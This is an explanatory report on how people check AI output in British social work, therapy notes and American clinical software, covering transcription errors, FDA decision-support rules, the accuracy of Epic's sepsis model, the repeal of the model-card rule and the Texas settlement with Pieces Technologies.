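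Firms could routinely check citations, but many have been slower to adopt AI than their own lawyers. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers increasingly prefer AI grounded in legal sources* (2026) reports that only 29% of those surveyed said AI was embedded in their organisation's strategy and operations, up from 17% in January. A useful version of the AI policy called for in Formal Opinion 512 would name the person who checks the citations.

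Some courts have considered making lawyers certify that a human has checked any AI-generated text. The Fifth Circuit decided against such a rule. Vaquill reports that in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended the lawyers involved from practising before it for six months. Like a doctor's sign-off on an AI scribe's note, a certificate doesn't prove that anyone checked the text. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that his filing in *Mata* was true and correct without having looked up any of the cases in it.

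## Social workers and therapists who use AI transcription

Many British social workers now write their notes of home visits with AI transcription tools, which do the same job as a doctor's AI scribe. A judge who doubts one of these notes usually can't check what the parents said, as she could look up a a doubtful legal citation, unless someone kept a recording of the visit. The best evidence on how social workers check the AI drafts comes from interviews, which can show what goes wrong but not how often. There is even less evidence about therapists.

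### Records that can count against a family

Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes* describes how the council uses a popular transcription tool. Staff copy the tool's summaries into the council's case management system, where they inform assessments, care planning and follow-up. In child protection, records like these can help a court decide whether a child should stay with her parents.

Patients and doctors normally want medical notes to be right for the same reason, but a father under investigation may not want the social worker in his home at all, and the council that writes the record may later rely on it against him. If he says he has never hit his son and the transcript omits the word "never", he would have to dispute a professional's signed record, and a court might think he had an obvious motive to lie. He could refuse to be recorded, but he might fear that refusing would look bad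 too.

In Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the legal charity JUSTICE, warns about the tools' effect on evidence in the family courts. She says some tools fill in gaps left by silences or poor audio, which makes hallucination a risk "as a design choice". Others delete the audio within 30 days as standard, so a court cannot listen to it.

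Courts had no recording when social workers wrote their notes by hand either, so in that respect deleting the audio leaves them no worse off. But a social worker who wrote her own note chose every sentence and could explain it in court. If software wrote a sentence about what a father said and she only approved it, she may not remember whether he said it.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

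The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription tools in social work, on 12 February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews covering 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that works on social care law.

Some accounts, such as Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), say the study included 39 social workers. But Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, says in the transcript of CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that the 39 also included council managers and experts from industry and academia. Either way, the researchers spoke to only two or three people per council, too few to describe how any one council works.

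The most serious error they described was a draft that said a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned suicide. The social worker deleted the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained wrong names, misheard dialect or what one worker called "gibberish". One child's file included somebody's remarks about a cat, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

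A draft can also misrepresent someone even when its facts are right. Several social workers found the tools' language "very academic and very formal". One said that the way her tool referred to children was horrific, and that she spent a lot of time rewriting it. Adults who grew up in care sometimes ask to see their files, and they may find their childhood described in language that feels foreign to them.

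One credible account from an interview is enough to show that a tool can invent a suicide risk, but 39 interviews cannot show how often this happens. Most councils don't know either, because they tend to evaluate the tools by how much time the tools save. Tests of AI medical scribes found verified errors in nearly a third of notes, but that figure may not apply to social work, where a home visit with several relatives talking at once could well be harder to transcribe than a medical consultation.

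### Two minutes or an hour

Some of the social workers checked each draft line by line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. CASCAIDr gives an hour as an example of how long careful checking can take. Two minutes may be enough for a short note of a phone call, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a long assessment that quickly.

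None of the interviewees told the researchers that AI errors had got into their own records, but several said they were seeing such errors in their colleagues' records. It seems more likely that some interviewees had missed errors, as most of the doctors who sent faulty replies to patients evidently had, than that their own records had none. The latter is possible, since people who agree to an interview about AI may check more carefully than their colleagues do. To find out, a council would have to keep the original recordings long enough to compare them with the signed records.

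The tools also helped workers, some of them greatly. Some halved the time they spent on documents, and some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Neurodivergent staff found the tools especially helpful. But whether a social worker has time to check her drafts depends partly on what her managers do with the time she saves. If they fill it with extra visits, she will have more drafts to check and no more time to check them. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker said her team was asked "How much time has it saved you?" more often than anything about quality.

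### Who answers for a mistake

The councils in the study made social workers responsible for checking and correcting the drafts, and the companies the institute interviewed agreed. Social workers generally accepted this as part of their professional ethics. Nobody had settled who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care. Bruff asked whether the blame should fall on the social worker alone or also on the companies that build the underlying models.

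Managers set rules on where staff could use the tools, but the rules varied widely. Some councils banned them from statutory assessments, safeguarding work and decisions about whether a person has the mental capacity to choose for herself. Others allowed or even encouraged these uses if the person consented and the worker reviewed the output. Some police forces prohibit AI recording, so social workers may be unable to use the tools at child protection meetings that police attend.

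Social workers had to use their own judgment where there was no clear rule. Some avoided recording children who had bad memories of police interviews, and some would not record people with paranoia or schizophrenia. Technical training could not replace this judgment, because it depends on knowing the client.

Training was uneven, and some workers felt they had had too little to benefit from the tools. The news summary in Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) describes workers as fully accountable "despite lack of training and guidance". The institute recommends teaching social workers and managers about hallucinations, bias, language and consent as well as general digital skills. Its interviews cannot be used to estimate what share of social workers has had such training.

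The British Association of Social Workers had already taken a similar position on responsibility. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that the association urged employers to train their staff and keep evaluating the tools, but warned that social workers are ultimately accountable. Their liability increases if they use AI on a personal device without their employer's permission.

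The regulator could give more detailed instructions, but Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* records a debate about whether this would contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for what they do. The objection seems weak, because a doctor is still accountable for a prescription when a guideline sets the maximum dose, and a social worker whose council bans AI from capacity assessments is still accountable for how she assesses capacity.

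The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published on 20 November, is the government's first guidance on AI across children's and adult social care in England. The guidance is non-statutory, but in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, says organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". That is more responsibility than the councils in the study seem to have taken on.

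### What vendors and councils say in reply

Beam, which makes Magic Notes, commissioned an evaluation of the tool in adult social care. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 British councils use Magic Notes, and that practitioners in the evaluation spent less time on records and engaged better with the people they supported. They also found inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions in the summaries, which sometimes took a long time to correct. The findings about errors are probably more reliable than the reported benefits, because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults. They also match what social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute.

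Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, gave the fullest defence of AI transcription from a council at the CELCIS webinar. Before the council adopted Magic Notes, its children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. In an adult protection pilot, the tool saved staff up to nine hours a week. Morgan said he would not use the time saved to give them more cases. Staff must edit every note before they copy it into the council's system, and their managers also check the notes' quality.

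The council made training compulsory for 1,100 staff but let them decide whether to use the tool, and about 300 now use it regularly. This is a sensible way to introduce it, since nobody has to sign drafts from a tool they distrust. But the rule that staff must edit every note does not guarantee a proper check, as the experiment with doctors' replies to patients showed. Managers are also supposed to ensure that records don't look as though AI wrote them. That should make the records more personal, but it could also make it harder for a court to tell that AI was involved. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, wants AI-generated records to be clearly identifiable.

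Morgan compared Magic Notes to a Dictaphone with a typist built in, though he admitted the comparison was crude. He said the council gathers the same data as before and does not use the tool to analyse it. But a full recording captures much that a social worker would never have written down, such as a neighbour's name or a joke. Unlike a typist, Magic Notes also selects what to leave out of a summary and suggests actions. A social worker who thinks of it as a Dictaphone will check for misheard words but may not check for invented ones.

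The government's main example of the benefits is a pilot at Swindon Borough Council, which cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. This 63% saving matches the Department of Health and Social Care's figure for administrative time. It is unclear whether the 1.5 hours includes a careful check. If it doesn't, and a careful check takes another hour, the saving falls to 38%. The assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. The department presents this as a gain, although each person had an hour less with the social worker during the assessment.

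Councils are also short of money. Eichler (2026, *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*) reports that an AI tool could help replace jobs that Worcestershire County Council is cutting. A council that has already cut staff because it expects AI to save work will find it hard to give the remaining staff more time to check the AI's output.

### What carers expect of the check

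The public seems to care a great deal about whether anyone checks AI drafts. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, described the design at the webinar. Each carer read one of three versions of an assessment of someone's care needs. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool produced a summary that the social worker checked. In the third, carers read about the tool but not about any check.

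Carers rated the process much worse on almost every measure when what they read didn't mention a check. With a check, they rated the tool better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the council would have enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on whether the council treated the applicant as a person. The researchers varied only what people read, so they measured the effect of promising a check, and a council could get the same approval even if its check was only a two-minute skim.

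The carers were also imagining an assessment that might lead to help. Parents who could lose a child might be harder to reassure, particularly if the person checking the note is also investigating them.

### Therapists and other mental health clinicians

A recorded therapy session may include things the client has never told anyone else, so the therapist has good reason to know where the recording goes. In *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, Hudson, Phan and Randall (2026) reviewed 35 studies of psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors and other mental health staff, found in a search on 5 May 2026. Many clinicians had little training in AI and were unsure how the systems worked or how to use them safely. Hudson and colleagues cite four studies for this but give no overall percentage, so it is unclear whether "many" means a majority.

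Clinicians in some of the studies asked how vendors would store and secure sensitive data and who would own it, though asking these questions does not show ignorance. Almost all the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and much of it is clinicians' accounts of their own attitudes. Only 4 of the 35 studies covered documentation or note-taking tools. The review therefore offers very little evidence about whether therapists who record their sessions know how long the vendor keeps the audio or who can listen to it.

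Clinicians considered paperwork one of the safest uses of AI, and Hudson and colleagues recommend that services start with it. It is probably safer than a chatbot that advises people in crisis, because a therapist can correct a draft before it affects anyone. But the invented suicidal thoughts in the social work study came from a documentation tool. If a therapist missed such an error, the next clinician to read the note might change the client's treatment because of it, even in a service that doesn't use AI for clinical decisions.

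Better design could make AI output easier for therapists to check. Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, built a tool that summarises what clients write between sessions, such as mood diaries, and links the summaries to the original entries. In a pilot with 14 therapists, the links helped them verify the summaries and increased their trust in the tool. That trust could become a problem if they stopped following the links. The links are useful because they lead to the client's own words, but a tool that transcribes sessions and then deletes the audio can link only to its own transcript.

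## American rules on what clinical software must show the clinician

In the United States, software that recommends diagnoses or treatments can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Since January 2025, a second federal rule has required vendors of patient record software to provide 31 pieces of information about their predictive tools, but the government is about to abolish it. Neither rule was likely to give a nurse the few facts she most needed about one widely used sepsis warning tool.

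### Four conditions for exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The consultancy Innolitics has published a transcript of this guidance as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

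1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
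4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she relies mainly on her own judgment.

A program that warns doctors when two drugs interact can meet all four conditions for the exemption. The FDA counts psychologists and clinical social workers as health care professionals, so the exemption can also cover software they use.

Under the exemption's condition about independent review, the clinician's check takes the place of the regulator's. The FDA recommends that vendors meet this condition by stating whom the software is for and what information it uses. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, with enough detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the patients in it resembled her own. For each patient, the software should point out anything that might affect the recommendation, such as a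 missing test result.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The vendor trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and explains its purpose, and the doctor does not have to decide urgently. The FDA still considers the program a device because the vendor does not adequately disclose which parts of the record it uses, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. If the vendor disclosed all this, the program could be exempt.

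So vendors have a commercial reason to be open about how their software works. But they only have to make an independent review possible. The FDA says some vendors may have to test whether users can understand the information, but it doesn't ask them to show that doctors read it or that reading it helps them notice errors. Given the low detection rates in experiments, many doctors would probably miss errors even with the information available.

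### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 guidance, and published a corrected version on 29 January. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the old disclosure requirements as "virtually impossible to meet", partly because it was unclear how a vendor could explain a recommendation fully without revealing trade secrets. The law firm Cooley calls the changes incremental in the title of *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The statutory conditions are the same because only Congress can change them.

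The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA has become more willing to permit such software. The FDA still considers it to fail the condition about recommendations, but does not intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

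A single recommendation is convenient for doctors, who don't need a list of five drugs when only one makes sense. But in practice the vendor will often be the one deciding that only one makes sense. A list at least shows the doctor that she has a choice. If the program names one antibiotic when two would be reasonable, she won't see the other on the screen.

The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the condition about recommendations. An article in the National Law Review reported that the FDA had removed most of this language but left it in at least one place, possibly by oversight. The FDA deleted further references to time-critical decisions in its correction of 29 January. Urgency now matters mainly for the condition about independent review. The FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive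 task still does not meet that condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation.

Two programs could therefore use the same information and have a different legal status. Suppose both calculate a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate the program if it predicts her long-term risk, but regulates it as a device if it predicts her risk over the next 24 hours.

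The FDA bases this distinction on automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations and can lead clinicians not to act when the software does not prompt them. It is sensible for a regulator not to rely on the clinician's check in those situations. However, the FDA does not consider how busy the clinician is. In its examples of exempt software, it expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying studies. A family doctor with a full waiting room may have no more time for this than a doctor in an emergency department.

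### Applying the test to a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software that searches patients' records for early signs. The software typically calculates a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

A sepsis alert uses medical information and goes to a professional. But it gives a specific warning about one disease, so it fails the condition about recommendations. It also fails the condition about independent review, because a nurse who receives it has to act quickly. It might even fail the condition about signals, since the FDA considers hourly heart-rate readings a pattern. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and raises an alarm.

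A sepsis alert would still be a device however much its vendor disclosed about it, because the decision is urgent. The exemption therefore gives its vendor no reason to disclose anything, but it does give the vendor of a program that suggests cholesterol drugs a reason to do so.

The FDA's classification also doesn't mean the FDA has tested a particular alert. The guidance is not legally binding and describes which products the FDA believes it may regulate, not which ones it has authorised. A nurse could learn from it that her hospital's sepsis alert ought to count as a device, but not how well the alert works.

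### The first version of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a major vendor of patient record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh, a doctor at the University of Michigan, and colleagues tested it on their hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019. They published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

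Singh and colleagues measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

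The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the stays with an alert (12%) involved sepsis, compared with 5% of the 31,484 stays without one. An alert therefore roughly doubled the probability of sepsis, and the absence of one should have reassured a nurse very little.

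The model was even less useful for finding patients whose treatment was late. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) had been identified by the model and had not received timely antibiotics. Most of the other patients it identified were already getting the treatment that an alert is supposed to prompt.

Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. As a result, the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the moment they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients.

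Researchers at Michigan later suspected that some of the data the model used reflected what doctors already believed, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a test, for example, a model could raise the patient's score because the order is in the record. She would then receive an alert that seemed to confirm her suspicion but was partly based on it.

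Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's AUC in earlier outside tests, so at its worst it did no better than chance. According to TechTarget, researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 outside tests, published up to August 2025, of Epic's decision tools and put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65.

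### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

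| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The results also supported Epic's own figures this time. The company had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Three of the four health systems reached at least 0.83, and Michigan fell just short.

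Yet the AUC is a poor guide to how much a nurse should trust an alert. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among Oregon's patients. Scores are not comparable between systems either. With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three systems, so a nurse who changed jobs would have to relearn what the scores meant.

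Epic advises hospitals not to use its sepsis model's scores in the first hour until blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or 42% of all cases. Doctors may have recognised sepsis at once in many of the excluded patients, but the model could not have helped with them.

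False alarms remain a serious problem. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the alerts were in use during the study. Researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could have helped make an uncertain case count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that sepsis was no more common after the new version was introduced than before.

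Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by running the second version in the background at nine hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. A vendor could therefore truthfully report an AUC of 0.94 by choosing the definition that produced the highest result.

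The choice of patients makes an even bigger difference. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Giving such people low scores is fairly easy. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, the ones a ward nurse would be watching. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

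The second version is clearly an improvement, but Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### What a nurse could have known

If a nurse at the Michigan hospital who received an alert from the first version in 2019 had found and understood Epic's information sheet, she would have known more about what Epic measured. But she would also have believed that the model was much more accurate than it was at her hospital, which would have misled her about her own patients.

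After a few weeks, experience would have taught her that most alerts were false alarms. It would have been harder for her to learn that the model missed two-thirds of cases, because missed cases do not appear on the screen as errors. She might remember one patient who deteriorated without an alert, but she would have needed the records of thousands of patients to work out the share of cases missed. Only the hospital had those records, and a research team had to analyse them.

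With the second version, a nurse would need to know which version her hospital uses, whether the patient's blood count is back, and what the hospital's own tests found. The most useful facts would fit in two sentences beside the alert. At Michigan's 60% threshold, for example, the text could state that about one in eight flagged patients has sepsis and that patients without an alert may still have it. The FDA's guidance similarly recommends that exempt software show the most relevant facts first and make the detail available separately.

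A hospital can write those two sentences only if it has tested the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without this testing, citing a 2025 study of American hospitals by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues. Testing can be demanding. Mass General Brigham trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits, ran it silently for almost six months and had specialists in emergency medicine, infectious diseases and digital health to interpret the results. A small rural hospital is unlikely to have such a team. Epic's software already holds most of the data needed, so Epic would be well placed to build in a standard test.

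Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can get the full details of how the model was developed. A hospital can therefore ask for them before it buys or upgrades, but a patient's family or an independent researcher may need someone at a hospital to share them.

### The rule that required 31 items of information

The federal government tried to make this kind of information routine with a rule called HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies patient record software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software. The rule therefore reached most American clinicians.

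From January 2025, vendors whose certified software came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to supply 31 "source attributes", also called an AI model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these attributes, which included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and the data it learned from. Vendors also had to explain how they had validated the tool, how well it performed and how they would monitor it. Separately, they had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

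With these items, clinicians could have answered some of the questions about Epic's model. If the card had explained that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis, a specialist could have seen at once why the reported accuracy might not apply to her hospital, but most nurses would not have. The vendor also supplied the performance figures itself, and an accurate figure from three other health systems could still mislead staff at a fourth.

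The rule did not require vendors to put any of this next to the alert. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they could provide the plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out". Healthcare Dive reported that vendors had to give access to "a limited set of identified users". A hospital's quality manager could therefore have had access to a complete model card that its nurses did not know existed.

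The rule also applied only to tools that vendors supplied as part of certified software. If a hospital bought a predictive tool separately from another company, the vendor of its record system did not necessarily have to produce a card for it.

There seems to be no published count of how many clinicians have opened a model card or changed a decision after reading one. Record software can log which pages people open, so it would be easy to count the openings. Some users of AI scribes in New Zealand had not read the terms of a product they or their practice had chosen. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert on a busy ward has not chosen the software and has far less time. The people most likely to read 31 items are probably those who decide whether to buy or switch on a tool.

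### The decision to abolish it

ONC proposed to abolish the model cards less than a year after they became compulsory. It published the proposal, HTI-5, on 29 December 2025 and accepted comments until 27 February 2026. HTI-5 would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven others, including the one that required model cards.

ONC argued that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. More generally, ONC said the criteria it wanted to cut covered features that were already well established, duplicated other requirements or hindered innovation. Tom Keane, the official in charge, called the proposal "a commonsense approach that removes redundant requirements", according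 to GovCIO Media's *Officials Say HTI-5 Proposal Reduces Complexity for Health IT Developers*.

In a letter of 27 February, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to removing the model card requirement and compared the card to a nutrition label (California Attorney General, 2026). HealthLeaders reported that he also called the requirement one of the most significant federal guardrails on AI in health care. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes critics' warning that removing it would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified record systems. The article argues that regulators misread the problem by treating transparency as paperwork whose burden outweighs its value.

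ONC has a point about clinicians at the bedside, since a nurse is unlikely to read 31 items before responding to an alert. Nobody seems to have shown that the cards helped patients, either. But less than a year was very little time to collect such evidence, so its absence doesn't show that the cards failed to help.

Like nutrition labels, the cards can be useful even if most clinicians ignore them. A hospital's purchasing committee can use them to compare two products, and a researcher can notice that a vendor tested its model on unusually healthy patients. Without the cards, each hospital has to ask the vendor for the same information. A large health system can require it in the contract, but a small one may have to accept what it is given.

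The argument about costs is difficult to judge. GovCIO Media put the expected savings from the whole proposal at $1.53 billion, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts them at $1.55 billion for the final rule. Both totals include many requirements unrelated to AI, so neither shows what vendors would save by not writing model cards. A vendor that tests its tools properly should already have most of the information a model card needs.

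ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the rule removes 14 criteria, down from the 34 ONC had proposed to remove. Nonalgorithmic reports that it still removes the model cards' 31 source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of health record software, said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. The statement does not single out the model cards, so it is not evidence that vendors found them especially burdensome.

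The abolition had not taken effect by early December 2026. ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Publication was due on 28 October, so the main effective date is 27 December. Vendors may keep publishing the cards voluntarily after that. Those who want their software to count as exempt from device regulation will also still have a reason to give clinicians much of the same information. But that incentive does not extend to sepsis alerts, which are among the tools for which hospitals most need that information.

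### A hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000

State law offers another way to deal with vendors' claims about accuracy. In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. The product had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

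Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton said an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The state alleged that advertising them may have violated its law against deceptive trade practices. The state does not appear to have published its own estimate of the error rate, and because the parties settled, no court decided whether Pieces' figures were false.

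There is good reason to doubt such a figure even without the state's evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, because at a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in that many. At five minutes each, this would take one full-time reviewer more than 12 years. The company could use AI to check faster, but its count would then depend on how strict the checking model was, as in Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes.

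A doctor who reads "severe hallucination rate" in an advertisement may think it measures how often the summaries are wrong, but it leaves out every hallucination the company considers less than severe.

If Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, the settlement requires it to explain clearly what the measure means. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the company may instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces also agreed to disclose how accurate its products are and to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on them, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

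Pieces paid no civil penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The agreement lasts five years, and the company can ask the state to end it after one year.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the agreement covered only that rate and that Paxton's press release had misrepresented the agreement. A company may well settle to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, so the agreement does not prove that Pieces misled anyone.

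The duty to explain a measure would help a doctor more than a ban on advertising it, because she could see, for instance, whether an error rate counts omissions as well as made-up information, and whether the company measured it before or after human review. But the settlement binds only Pieces, so another vendor could advertise a similar figure in Texas until the state decided to investigate.

A hospital could check 300 randomly chosen summaries in about 25 hours, without waiting for that. If it found no serious errors, it could be fairly confident that they affect fewer than 1 in 100 summaries, though it couldn't realistically verify a rate of 1 in 100,000. If it found several serious errors, it would know that the advertised rate did not hold for the summaries its own staff were reading.

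## The EU AI Act's duties for providers and professional users

The European Union's AI Act will require vendors of "high-risk" products to design them so that people can oversee them, and to tell customers how accurate they are and when they are likely to fail. Hospitals, courts and other organisations that use these products will have to choose competent people to oversee them. But these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, and they probably won't apply to most AI scribes and legal research tools.

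The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full text with the changes marked. The Act calls a vendor a "provider" and an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". A doctor or lawyer with her own practice can also be a deployer, because the definition covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes.

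### How the duties fit together

When a hospital buys high-risk software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, Article 13 requires the vendor to supply instructions that explain what the software is for, how accurate it was in tests and what is known to make it less accurate. The instructions must also cover foreseeable risks to patients' health, the maintenance and updates the software needs, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the vendor must also describe how well the software works for particular groups of patients and the data used to train and test it.

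A radiologist who read the instructions in full would know much more about her software's failure modes than most users of AI scribes know about theirs. She could still be misled, because the vendor chooses how to measure accuracy, and results from other hospitals may not hold at hers. She may also never see the instructions, since the Act requires them to be comprehensible to the deploying organisation but does not require anyone to display them on her screen.

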